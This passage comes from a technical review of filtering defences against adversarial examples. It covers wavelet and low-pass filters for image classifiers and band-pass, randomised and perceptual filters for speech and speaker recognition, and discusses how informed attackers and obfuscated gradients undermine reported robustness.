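The wavelet filter raised accuracy under attack by 10 to 14 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. It kept about 21 per cent of the coefficients, compared with 37 per cent for the low-pass filter. Unlike the low-pass filter, it could keep fine detail in some parts of an image and remove it from others.

An elliptic filter with the same passband could not do this either, so it would probably perform about as badly as the Fourier filter. This inference is based on one small network and one set of images.

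Nayak and colleagues' defence filters the image and then rebuilds it with a neural network. Adding this network raised accuracy under PGD attack from 14.0 to 31.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.9 to 73.8 per cent.

They trained this network to make the rebuilt image resemble the clean one and to make the copied classifier produce the same outputs for attacked and clean images. When they trained it only to match the clean image's pixels, accuracy under PGD reached just 16.0 per cent. The improvement therefore came mostly from training on attacked images using the classifier's outputs, and very little from restoring lost detail.

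The result also depended on how good the attacker's copy was. When the copy was a ResNet-18, the full defence's accuracy under PGD fell to 21.9 per cent.

### Matching the filter to the attack

A defender needs a stronger filter against a stronger attack, but usually doesn't know how strong the attack will be. Prakash and colleagues repeated their tests with longer perturbations, some of them visible, and kept the same settings. When FGSM noise grew from 0.05 to 0.12 of the image's length, accuracy fell from 81.5 to 70.4 per cent. For DeepFool, a fourfold increase lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so longer noise is not always more harmful to a defended network if the attacker has ignored the defence.

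Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023), in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, mapped the relation in more detail. They used a Gaussian filter, a blur whose gain falls gradually with frequency. They tested EfficientNetB3, a standard image classifier, and a small network with about 900,000 parameters on four datasets, ranging from photographs of hand gestures to ImageNet. For each combination of network and dataset, they tried 441 pairs of FGSM strength and blur width.

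Without a filter, the small network's accuracy on a set of natural images dropped to chance once the FGSM perturbation reached 4 to 5 per cent of the pixel range, or 10 to 13 levels. As the blur widened, accuracy rose to a peak, then fell as the blur destroyed the features that the network needed. Stronger attacks required a wider blur, and even the best filter was less effective against them.

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok explain the peak by comparing each picture with its blurred version. As the blur widened, the noise lost its resemblance to its unblurred form faster than the image did. With a blur of more than 10 pixels, hardly any of the noise pattern remained.

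To recommend a single width, they chose the one with the highest total accuracy over all attack strengths. They measured its benefit as a ratio of error rates:

G = (1 − accuracy without the filter) / (1 − accuracy with the filter)

G was at least 1.4 in every case and 8.8 on average. A few easy cases can raise the average a lot, because a drop in errors from 20 to 2 per cent gives G = 10, while a drop from 70 to 50 per cent gives G = 1.4. FGSM was the only attack tested, and Ziyadinov and Tereshonok warn that the filter may not work against low-frequency noise.

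Training some of the networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred images widened the range of useful filters. On the hand gestures, this training helped as long as the FGSM noise stayed below about 3 per cent of the pixel range. Above that, a network trained only on sharp images gained more from the filter.

A possible reason is the shift of the noise into the passband that Huang and colleagues saw after training on filtered images.

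### Adding the coarse image to the network's input

A defender can give the network both the original image and a filtered copy. Zheng, Qiu and colleagues call this WED in *Resisting Adversarial Examples via Wavelet Extension and Denoising*. They took the LL sub-band of each CIFAR-10 image, enlarged it to full size and stacked it on the original, so that the network received six channels instead of three. Zheng (2020) explains in *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* that the db4 wavelet gives an LL sub-band of 19 by 19 values for each colour, which the program crops to 16 by 16 and then enlarges to 32 by 32.

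They trained a ResNet-29 on these stacked images. When classifying a new image, but not during training, the program also denoises the original half with wavelet thresholding. The six-channel network classified 91.96 per cent of the full test set correctly, compared with 92.27 per cent for the ordinary one, so the extra channels barely reduced accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues attacked 100 test images that the ordinary network classified correctly. The FGSM-type attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.005, only about 1.3 levels out of 255. The table compares WED with wavelet approximation and Pixel Deflection. The last column shows results for noise that the attacker computed from WED's own network.

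| Attack | No filter | Wavelet approximation | Pixel Deflection | WED | WED, noise from its own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | 92% | 97% | |
| FGSM | 39% | 84% | 84% | 94% | 62% |
| Iterative FGSM | 21% | 85% | 86% | 93% | 48% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 29% | 84% | 86% | 92% | 50% |
| JSMA | 0% | 60% | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 87% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| L-BFGS | 0% | 86% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
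| C&W | 0% | 86% | 95% | 97% | 97% |

The test used 100 images, so a lead of 7 percentage points amounts to seven images. The comparison also favours WED because of how the attacks were computed. Zheng and colleagues say that the attacker used a separately trained network of the same type, but several attacks reduced the unfiltered network's accuracy to exactly 0 per cent, which would be unusual for small perturbations computed on another network. In a longer account, Zheng describes the attacks as computed on the undefended model.

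If so, wavelet approximation and Pixel Deflection protected the same network that the attacker had used, whereas WED switched to a new one with different weights, which may explain part of WED's lead.

The last column supports this explanation. When the attacker used WED's own network, accuracy under iterative FGSM fell from 93 to 48 per cent, even though the noise was no larger. Zheng and colleagues call this test white-box, but the attacker computed noise for all six channels and added only the three channels that belong to the original image, without accounting for the denoiser or how that noise would affect the coarse copy.

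They argue that gradient attacks can't easily do better because the wavelet steps are not differentiable. But the steps that produce the coarse copy are differentiable, because extracting and enlarging the LL sub-band are linear operations. An attacker can therefore calculate exactly how a change to the image affects that part of the input.

In the last column, the denoiser did help. The six-channel network scored 24 per cent without it and 48 per cent with it under iterative FGSM, and 77 and 97 per cent under L-BFGS. At such small perturbation sizes, wavelet denoising can therefore restore the correct classification of many images even when the attacker knows the classifier's weights, as long as the attacker does not account for the filter.

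### A learned denoiser that uses wavelets

*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelet sub-bands as one input to a trained denoiser. The denoiser is built from transformer blocks, which relate different parts of their input to one another. One branch receives the pixels of the attacked image, and another receives the sum of the image's three detail sub-bands, enlarged to full size. The denoiser repeats this on the LL sub-band and then on that sub-band's own LL sub-band, so it works at three scales.

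At each scale, cross-attention uses the pixel features to select information from the wavelet features. The denoiser then combines the scales and outputs a cleaned image. Pramanick and colleagues trained it on attacked images to reproduce the clean originals. They then froze the denoiser and retrained the classifier on its output.

They used ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 as classifiers, with stronger noise in training than in testing. For ResNet-34 the results were:

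| Dataset | Size of test noise | Clean, no defence | PGD, denoiser only | PGD, denoiser and retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.2 | 99.10% | 89.83% | 98.37% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 91.54% | 78.77% | 88.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 92.11% | 74.81% | 83.29% |

The noise limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.05, or nearly 13 levels out of 255, about ten times the limit of the FGSM-type attacks on WED. An undefended ResNet-34 classified 1.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the momentum version of iterative FGSM, and the full defence raised this to 84.0 per cent.

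Retraining the classifier added between 8 and 15 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. A denoiser leaves traces in an image, and a classifier that wasn't trained on denoised images will sometimes process those traces as features. Retraining reduces these errors. It may also have helped in the same way as WED's new network, if Pramanick and colleagues computed the noise on the classifier's old weights.

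Another result suggests that the attacks did not target the defended systems. In the same comparison, ordinary adversarial training scored 64.8 per cent under PGD on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues had computed the noise on the adversarially trained network itself and measured only 51.7 per cent, even at the smaller limit of 8/255. The networks and training recipes differ, but adversarial training should not do better against a much larger perturbation if the attack is equally well targeted.

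All four test attacks were FGSM or closely related methods, so the tests provide little evidence of how the denoiser would handle unfamiliar noise. Pramanick and colleagues give the clean accuracy of the undefended classifier but not of the defended one, so the defence's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. This matters because a denoiser trained to remove strong noise might also alter images that contain none.

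They also did not test a version without the wavelet branch, so the wavelets could account for anywhere from none to most of the result. They did vary the number of attention heads, which work in parallel inside each transformer block. Going from one head to four raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 62.6 to 83.3 per cent, but made almost no difference on MNIST. The size of the denoiser clearly matters for complex pictures.

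## Tests on speech and speaker recognition

Sound is the natural place to test filters like the elliptic one, because audio engineers routinely use sharp frequency filters and speech needs only part of the frequency range that a recording can hold. Researchers have put filters in front of speech recognisers, which turn a recording into text, and speaker recognisers, which decide whose voice it contains. None of these researchers names an elliptic design, but some of their filters cut off at nearly the same frequencies as the worked design, and several studies include attackers who knew about the filter.

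### Comparing two transcripts

FIRM, a detector built by Tao and colleagues, transcribes each recording twice, once as it arrives and once after a recursive low-pass filter. If the two transcripts differ too much, it treats the recording as an attack. It measures the difference by the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of word substitutions, deletions and insertions in one transcript relative to the other, which has N words.

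In one example, filtering a clean recording of a 24-word sentence changed one word of the transcript, from "less" to "left". Adversarial noise made the recogniser transcribe the recording as an entirely different sentence, about a man called Will. Filtering the attacked recording restored the original sentence, with four errors.

A filter has to do less to detect an attack than to repair the audio. For detection, it only has to disrupt the attacker's sentence while leaving clean speech clear enough for the recogniser to transcribe.

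Tao and colleagues tested two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo, against four attacks, mostly with 1,000 attacked recordings per attack. Each attack aimed to produce a particular false transcript. Two attacks, including an audio version of Carlini–Wagner (C&W), limit the size of the noise. The other two hide it beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies, and one of them also optimises the noise to work when played in a room.

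The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked recording has a higher WER than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Recogniser and attack | Fixed filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, weighted sampling (a variant of C&W) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSpeech, C&W | 0.991 | 0.972 |
| Lingvo, C&W | 1.000 | 1.000 |
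| Lingvo, hidden noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lingvo, hidden noise trained for rooms | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| DeepSpeech, C&W, informed attacker | 0.622 | 0.963 |
| Lingvo, C&W, informed attacker | 0.711 | 1.000 |
| Lingvo, hidden noise, informed attacker | 0.761 | 1.000 |

The fixed filter did very well against attackers who did not know about it, except on noise trained to work in rooms. A room's echoes act as a linear filter, so noise that survives them may also be more likely to survive a low-pass filter.

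The AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, but a working detector needs one. Tao and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each attack, and for the fixed filter these ranged from a WER of 0.13 to 0.90. A defender who does not know which attack is coming has to use a single threshold, and would probably miss more attacks or raise more false alarms than the study reports.

### Redrawing the coefficients

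The random filter computes each output sample from three input samples and its own last two outputs:

y_t = c₀x_t + c₁x_{t−1} + c₂x_{t−2} + c₃y_{t−1} + c₄y_{t−2}

For every output sample, the program draws five new numbers between 0 and 1 and divides each by their sum, so the coefficients add up to 1.

Each output is therefore a weighted average of five values. If the five are nearly equal, every draw gives nearly the same result. If they alternate between 10 and −10, the output can be anywhere between those two values. Slow changes in the sound pass through almost undisturbed, while fast ones partly become random noise, some of it at low frequencies.

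FIRM's filter takes a weighted average, so for any given set of draws it can't increase the largest change that an attacker makes to a sample. The elliptic filter in the worked design could multiply that change by 2.57. However, an average with positive weights can't have as sharp an edge as the elliptic filter. FIRM's filter is also recursive, but its edge is much more gradual and it weakens much of the speech band. Averaged over all possible draws, it behaves exactly like a fixed filter with all five coefficients equal to 0.2. At 16,000 samples a second, that fixed filter has a gain of 0.80 at 1 kHz, 0.52 at 2 kHz and 0.16 at 4 kHz, while the elliptic filter's gain stays above 0.89 up to 4 kHz.

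The number of coefficients mattered more than the distribution they came from. The AUC against C&W on DeepSpeech fell from 0.991 with three coefficients to 0.893 with eleven. Seven coefficients worked best against the noise trained for rooms.

### How strong was the informed attack?

To attack the filter and recogniser together, an attacker needs the gradient through the filter. This is expensive to compute for a recursive filter, because each output depends on all the earlier samples. Tao and colleagues found a shortcut, which they illustrate with the filter

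y_t = (x_t + x_{t−1} + y_{t−2}) / 3

The filter turns a single pulse of height 1 into 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/27, 1/27 and so on. The samples after the first 21 add up to about 0.00001, which is less than half a quantization step even for the loudest pulse in a 16-bit recording. The attacker can therefore replace the filter with a weighted sum of the latest 21 input samples and lose almost no accuracy.

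This was enough to defeat the fixed filter. In the worst case, on DeepSpeech, the detector caught 25 per cent of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of clean recordings.

The random filter has no fixed response for an attacker to unfold. Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 versions of it, found that the response to a pulse mostly died out within 20 samples, and attacked a short fixed filter instead. That attack failed almost completely. They describe their method as an approximation, chosen because an exact attack would have needed too much computation, and say that an attacker who modelled the randomness better might evade FIRM. FIRM's developers ran the test themselves, using 100 recordings, and did not include the noise trained for rooms.

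*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), which introduced the SpeakerGuard test platform, attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One defence, FeCo, groups similar short frames of a recording's features, starting from random groups, and replaces each group with its average. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 85.5 per cent accuracy under 100 steps of PGD when the attacker averaged over 50 draws. With 275 draws and smaller steps, accuracy on a sample of 1,000 recordings fell to 60.6 per cent. That was still better than the 47 per cent from adversarial training alone, but much of the apparent robustness had come from an attack that was too weak. FIRM's score of 0.96 may also be due to a weak attack.

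### A sharp low-pass filter in front of a speaker recogniser

The SpeakerGuard study compared 22 transformations of the input, two of which are close to elliptic filters. One is a low-pass filter with the band edges already mentioned, 4,000 and 4,500 Hz. The other is a band-pass filter that keeps 300 to 4,000 Hz and suppresses everything below 150 Hz and above 6,000 Hz.

The recogniser had to identify ten speakers from 1,000 recordings, without being retrained for the filters. Most attacks could change each sample by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table's second column gives the signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for quieter noise. Every 10 dB means a tenfold difference in energy. C&W's confidence setting determines how far past the class boundary the attack goes.

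| Unaware attack | Signal-to-noise ratio | No filter | Low-pass | Band-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.8% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| FGSM | 28.5 dB | 42.3% | 59.8% | 51.4% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 32.8 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C&W, confidence 0 | 53.0 dB | 6.5% | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| C&W, confidence 10 | 47.1 dB | 0.0% | 59.7% | 52.9% |
| C&W, confidence 20 | 42.1 dB | 0.0% | 22.2% | 21.2% |
| C&W, confidence 50 | 30.4 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
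| FAKEBOB | 31.4 dB | 19.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| SirenAttack | 31.0 dB | 18.7% | 81.5% | 76.8% |
| Kenansville | 8.7 dB | 8.0% | 10.6% | 11.6% |

FAKEBOB and SirenAttack use only the recogniser's outputs and stop as soon as its answer changes. The low-pass filter repaired many of the recordings made by these two attacks, and most of those made by C&W at its lowest confidence setting. It repaired none of those made by PGD, which continues after the answer has changed. In these tests, the attacker did not know about the filter.

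The difference depends on how much an attack's noise can be weakened and still change the network's answer. Loudness does not explain it, because FGSM's noise was louder than PGD's and did less damage. With C&W at confidence 0, noise 53 dB below the voice can be enough to change the answer, and PGD's noise was about 20 dB stronger. Tao and colleagues found that in speech recognition, noise with an L-infinity limit is spread almost evenly over frequency. If the same holds here, removing the upper half of the frequency range halves the noise's energy, a reduction of only 3 dB.

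The comparison is rough, because noise from the two attacks may not be equally effective at causing errors, but it suggests that a steeper filter edge would not help here. An elliptic filter with the same band edges would very probably also have failed against PGD.

Unlike the other attacks, the Kenansville attack splits a recording into components and rebuilds it without some of them. A filter that only removes parts of a signal cannot restore the missing components, and neither of the two filters helped much against this attack.

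Because PGD had already reduced the low-pass filter's accuracy to zero, the study did not run an informed version of it. It did compare unaware and informed versions of SirenAttack at ten times the usual noise limit:

| Filter | Unaware SirenAttack | Informed SirenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Band-pass | 48.0% | 16.3% |
| Down-sampling and recovery | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 42.9% | 0.0% |

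The low-pass filter performed best of the four, but SirenAttack searches without gradients and is much weaker than PGD. The 42 per cent figure therefore does not indicate how well the filter would work against a strong attacker.

The study also tested the filters against "hidden voice" attacks, which distort a recording until people hear only noise while the machine still recognises the speaker. The filters performed much as they had against small perturbations, although these distortions are larger. An attack that reversed short stretches of the sound succeeded in 96.1 per cent of cases without a filter and 42.4 per cent with the low-pass filter. Attackers who tested their recordings against the filtered system raised the latter figure to 78.5 per cent. With the band-pass filter, the same testing raised the success rate from 31.6 to 70.8 per cent.

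Adversarial training did not make up for what the low-pass filter missed in one neural speaker recogniser. With the filter built in and the whole system trained on attacked recordings, the recogniser identified only 2 per cent of the test recordings correctly, compared with 95.7 per cent after adversarial training without a filter. It reached only 24 per cent on its own training data. Speech below 4 kHz probably holds enough information to identify a speaker, since the other recogniser in the study lost only 3 points with the same filter. The training itself probably went wrong, though the study does not establish why.

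### Forcing the attacker to make noise

*Dompteur* assumes that nobody can prevent every attack on a speech recogniser. It describes a system that removes sound people can't hear, so that attackers can no longer hide noise there. The aim is to force them to use noise loud enough for a listener to notice.

The program divides the recording into short, overlapping frames and takes the Fourier transform of each. It compares the size of each coefficient, S, with the level H at which a person could hear it:

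M = 0 if S ≤ H + Φ, and 1 otherwise

Multiplying the coefficients by M deletes the inaudible ones. This is the hard thresholding rule from wavelet denoising, applied to Fourier coefficients with a threshold from a model of human hearing. A loud tone raises this threshold, H, at nearby frequencies and for a fraction of a second afterwards, because the ear needs time to recover. The setting Φ makes the filter delete more coefficients. At 14 dB, the filter keeps only coefficients at least five times as large as H. A band-pass filter then removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

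Dompteur combines a band-pass filter, similar to an elliptic filter, with a step similar to wavelet thresholding. Its band-pass filter cuts off more sharply than any elliptic filter because it sets the unwanted coefficients to zero.

The developers trained the speech recogniser Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech. With the band-pass filter alone, its word error rate on clean recordings fell slightly, from 5.90 to 5.55 per cent. This was the best result from many combinations of cut-offs, each trained three times, so part of the gain may be luck. Adding the hearing threshold raised the error rate to 6.10 per cent at Φ = 0 and 7.83 per cent at Φ = 14 dB. Training on filtered speech mattered, as training on filtered images had, because an ordinary Kaldi had an error rate of 8.74 per cent on speech with the inaudible parts removed.

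For the attack, the developers assumed complete knowledge of the system, and they passed the gradient through both filters. The attacker had to make 50 recordings of about five seconds each come out as "send secret financial report", with no limit on the noise. The developers tried four step sizes and kept the quietest success for each recording:

| Φ | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
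|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | |

A negative ratio means the noise is stronger than the speech. Removing only inaudible sounds (Φ = 0) prevented no attacks and made the noise just 2.4 dB stronger. The defence became effective when it also removed quiet sounds that people can hear.

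The paper's main result is that attackers had to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between undefended attacks that hide their noise, at 8.7 dB, and the successful attacks at Φ = 12 dB. Only two attacks succeeded at Φ = 12 dB, so the average is a poor guide to how loud an attack would have to be. The steady fall in the number of successes is better evidence that the defence works. The developers also had 355 people listen to the recordings, and report that the listeners could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from clean speech.

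An attacker can also hide a command in sounds other than speech. At Φ = 0, all 50 attacks on music succeeded, compared with 45 on the undefended recogniser, and they needed slightly less noise. At Φ = 12 dB, only three succeeded. For birdsong, the number of successful attacks fell from 50 to five.

### What the band-pass filter contributed

The developers also attacked recognisers that had the band-pass filter but no hearing threshold. They used 20 recordings for each band and stopped after 1,000 iterations, half as many as in the main test.

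| Band kept | Clean word error rate | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 5.90% | 18 of 20 | 7.82 dB |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 5.94% | 18 of 20 | 7.55 dB |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 6.40% | 11 of 20 | 7.27 dB |
| 500–7,000 Hz | 6.50% | 20 of 20 | 8.45 dB |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 6.33% | 17 of 20 | 7.90 dB |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 7.09% | 12 of 20 | 7.39 dB |

These results are the most useful evidence of how well an elliptic filter could protect speech recognition against an informed attacker. Narrowing the frequency band hardly changed how loud the noise had to be for the attack to work, because the attacker moved the noise into the remaining frequencies. Lowering the upper limit from 7,000 to 5,000 Hz also made almost no difference to the attack's success rate.

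At 3,000 Hz, the number of successful attacks fell to 11 or 12 out of 20, and clean accuracy dropped only a little. The narrow band may have helped, although more iterations might have produced more successes. Any benefit came from moving the band edge rather than sharpening it, because the filter's edge was already perfectly sharp.

Dompteur combines a fixed frequency band with a hearing threshold. The fixed band lets an attacker use any frequency inside it, whatever the speaker is saying. The hearing threshold also removes quiet sound between the stronger parts of the voice, where a small amount of noise would otherwise get through. This reduces accuracy on clean speech more than the fixed band does.

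### Perceptual transformations

WaveGuard (2021) detects attacks on speech recognisers much as FIRM does, by comparing transcripts made before and after transforming the audio. Its code, listed on Ecosyste.ms, offers five transformations. The three simple ones are filtering, rounding the samples to fewer levels, and lowering the sampling rate before raising it again. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description. One uses the energy in frequency bands that widen towards high pitches, roughly as in human hearing. The other, linear predictive coding, uses a small number of coefficients that predict each sample from the ones before it.

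WaveGuard reports that rebuilding sound from a perceptual description can withstand even an attacker with full knowledge. Because the description keeps only the energy in each frequency band, the fine structure of the sound has to be generated anew, and noise that depends on the original structure is lost. A low-pass filter, in contrast, leaves any noise within its passband unchanged.

Speech codecs such as MP3 also discard sounds that people are unlikely to hear, and the SpeakerGuard study tested seven of them. Against ten steps of PGD by an attacker unaware of the defence, accuracy was only 17.4 per cent with Opus, the best codec, and zero with the low-pass filter.

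With constant-bit-rate codecs, accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not fall when the attacker knew of the codec. The study attributes this to the attack rather than to the codecs. Codecs round their values, which leaves no usable gradient, so the attacker used BPDA. This method treats the codec as if it had changed nothing, but these codecs change the waveform considerably and shift it slightly in time, which made the gradient inaccurate. FAKEBOB, which estimates the gradient from the recogniser's outputs, did better once it took the codec into account. Accuracy under this attack fell from 76.4 to 23.1 per cent with AAC and from 71.1 to 54.2 per cent with MP3, both at a constant bit rate.

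C&W, which has no fixed noise limit, still succeeded in most cases but needed far more noise. Against MP3 at a constant bit rate, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 53.0 to 34.7 dB, a 67-fold increase in the noise's energy. As with Dompteur, the defence made the attack more noticeable but did not rule it out. Against MP3 at a variable bit rate, which follows the sound more closely, the attack succeeded with a drop of about 4 dB at most.

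### Wavelet denoising of attacked speech

Wavelet denoising has been studied much less for sound than for images. The project described in Ecosyste.ms' *advdefensecm* (2023) applies it to spoofing countermeasures, networks that try to tell a live speaker from a synthetic or replayed voice. Its developers tested VisuShrink, which uses the universal threshold, and, separately, a band-pass filter from the audio program SoX against FGSM and PGD. In their sound samples, the band-pass filter removed more audible noise than VisuShrink. They add that an attacked recording does not necessarily sound noisier than a clean one, so listening is a poor way to judge whether a filter has removed the attack. The description gives no accuracy figures.

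VisuShrink would probably remove some speech along with the noise, because the universal threshold is higher than adversarial noise requires, as it is for images. If an attacker changes every sample of a four-second recording by 0.002 up or down, the threshold is about 0.0094, but the noise can't change a Haar coefficient at the finest level by more than 0.0028. Thresholding would delete any speech sound whose coefficients lie between those two values. Consonants such as "f" and "th" are at particular risk because they consist mostly of faint, noise-like sound. BayesShrink's lower thresholds might preserve more of these sounds, as they preserved more detail in images.

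Either filter may remove less of the noise from later attacks. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) masks the low-energy parts of a voice's spectrum before computing the perturbation. If this keeps the noise out of those parts, the noise will lie mainly where the voice is strong. A low-pass filter has to let these frequencies through, and wavelet thresholding leaves large coefficients nearly intact.

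The paper presents the attack's adversarial noise as a way to protect people's voices from misuse, for example in deepfakes. This reverses the usual roles, because the speaker adds the noise and someone who wants to exploit the recording has a reason to filter it out. A filter that reliably removed adversarial noise would help that person just as much as it would help the owner of a voice lock.

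## What happens when the attacker knows the filter

FIRM's fixed filter detected most attacks on speech recognition until the attacker took the filter into account. Other filters have the same weakness, because an attacker can treat a known filter as the first layer of the network.

If g is the filter and f the network, the whole system computes f(g(x)). PGD can attack this combined function just as it would attack f alone, because it needs only the loss and its gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that when g is smooth, the gradient of the combined function is often enough to defeat the defence. An elliptic filter is linear, so this gradient is exact. Soft thresholding with a fixed threshold is nearly as easy to differentiate, because its gradient is 1 for the coefficients it keeps and 0 for those it deletes.

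The filter can still make the attack harder, because the network no longer responds to the frequencies the filter removes. A linear classifier shows how much this helps.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x, and a filter H keeps some frequencies unchanged and removes all the others. The filtered score w·Hx equals (Hw)·x, so only the part of the weights inside the passband still matters. Let ρ be that part's share of the energy of the weights:

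ρ = ‖Hw‖² / ‖w‖²

The attacker may use any perturbation with an L2 length of at most ε. Without a filter, the best choice is to align the perturbation with w, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖. An unaware attacker does the same when there is a filter, and the shift is then

w·H(εw/‖w‖) = ε‖Hw‖²/‖w‖ = ερ‖w‖

An informed attacker aligns the perturbation with Hw instead, and achieves

ε‖Hw‖ = ε√ρ‖w‖

The unaware attacker uses up part of the size limit on frequencies that never reach the classifier. The informed attacker puts the whole perturbation into the passband and loses strength only because there are fewer weights left to exploit. In units of ε‖w‖, the shifts are:

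| Share of weight energy in the passband (ρ) | No filter | Filter, unaware attacker | Filter, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

At ρ = 0.25, the unaware attacker needs a perturbation four times as long as before to change the answer, and the informed attacker needs one twice as long. A test with an unaware attacker therefore overstates the protection by a factor of two, and at ρ = 0.01 by a factor of ten. The elliptic filter in the earlier example followed the same pattern under an L-infinity limit.

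These figures are too favourable to the filter, because it also removes part of the true signal. Suppose that the score of a clean image lies above the threshold by a margin M, and that the filter reduces this margin to sM. The informed attacker then has less distance to cover, and the shortest successful perturbation changes by a factor of

s / √ρ

With ρ = 0.25 and s = 0.9, an attacker who knows the filter needs a perturbation 1.8 times as long as without it. With s = 0.5, the filter makes no difference. With s = 0.4, the factor falls to 0.8, which makes the classifier easier to attack. For an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, the factor is s/ρ, which is 1.6 when s = 0.4. A defender who tested only against this kind of attacker would think the filter had helped.

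A defender can try to recover the lost margin by retraining the classifier on filtered inputs. These contain nothing outside the passband, so weights on those frequencies no longer reduce the training error. Training methods usually penalise large weights as well, which shrinks the unused ones towards zero. Almost all the energy of the weights then lies in the passband, so ρ approaches 1 and the filter no longer removes anything useful to the attacker.

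In a deep network, the gradient at the current image replaces w. The gradient changes from image to image, so ρ has no single value. The linear case still explains why Huang and colleagues saw perturbations move to low frequencies after training a network on filtered images.

It may also explain a result in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which tested a defence called the robust sparse Fourier transform. This defence keeps the largest coefficients of an image's discrete cosine transform and deletes the rest, which is similar to hard thresholding of wavelet coefficients. Its developers had trained the classifier on images compressed this way. They claimed over 75 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change any 55 pixels by any amount, although changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different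 digit.

The filter's developers had shown only that it counteracted attacks on an unfiltered classifier. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The difference was within the margin of error, so the filter gave no measurable protection.

### Misleading gradients

Some filters seem to resist informed attacks because they give the attacker no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. The network may be as vulnerable as before, but an attack that follows the gradient can't find a perturbation that fools it.

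If a filter rounds every coefficient to the nearest multiple of 10, then 14.9 becomes 10 and 15.1 becomes 20. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually has no effect on the output. PGD therefore makes no progress, although a change of 0.2 in the right coefficient would move the output by 10. JPEG compression rounds in this way. Hard thresholding also jumps at its threshold, but it gives a correct gradient for the coefficients that survive.

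An attacker who knows the filter can attack the filtered network with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the approximation that Shaham and colleagues used for a single step. A filter has to leave clean images nearly unchanged, so its output g(x) is close to its input x, and the attacker can compute gradients as if the filter returned x itself. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but the errors matter less over many steps.

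Randomised filters also mislead the attacker, because the gradient depends partly on the random draw and a perturbation that works on one draw may fail on the next. The attacker can find perturbations that work on most draws by averaging the gradient over many of them, as the SpeakerGuard study did.

Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. Its developers had measured 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack, which considered only a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns. They had dismissed an attack on a wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging over random patterns, with the perturbation limited to about 8/255.

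A very long calculation can also make gradients useless, because they may shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit as they pass back through it. This mainly affects defences that use a generative model to rebuild the image in many steps.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference whose developers had claimed robustness against fully informed attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. They also list several signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

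- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the gradient does better than one who has it.
- Random guessing finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much higher size limit doesn't help the attack, or some images remain correctly classified with no limit at all.

The audio codecs in the SpeakerGuard study showed one of these signs, because knowing the codec helped FAKEBOB but not PGD.

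### Re-evaluations of filtering defences

Prakash and colleagues anticipated an attack on filter and network together when they developed Pixel Deflection. They write that attackers can easily circumvent a differentiable defence by taking the gradient through it, so they made theirs non-differentiable. It randomly replaces pixels, which breaks the gradient, and then applies wavelet denoising.

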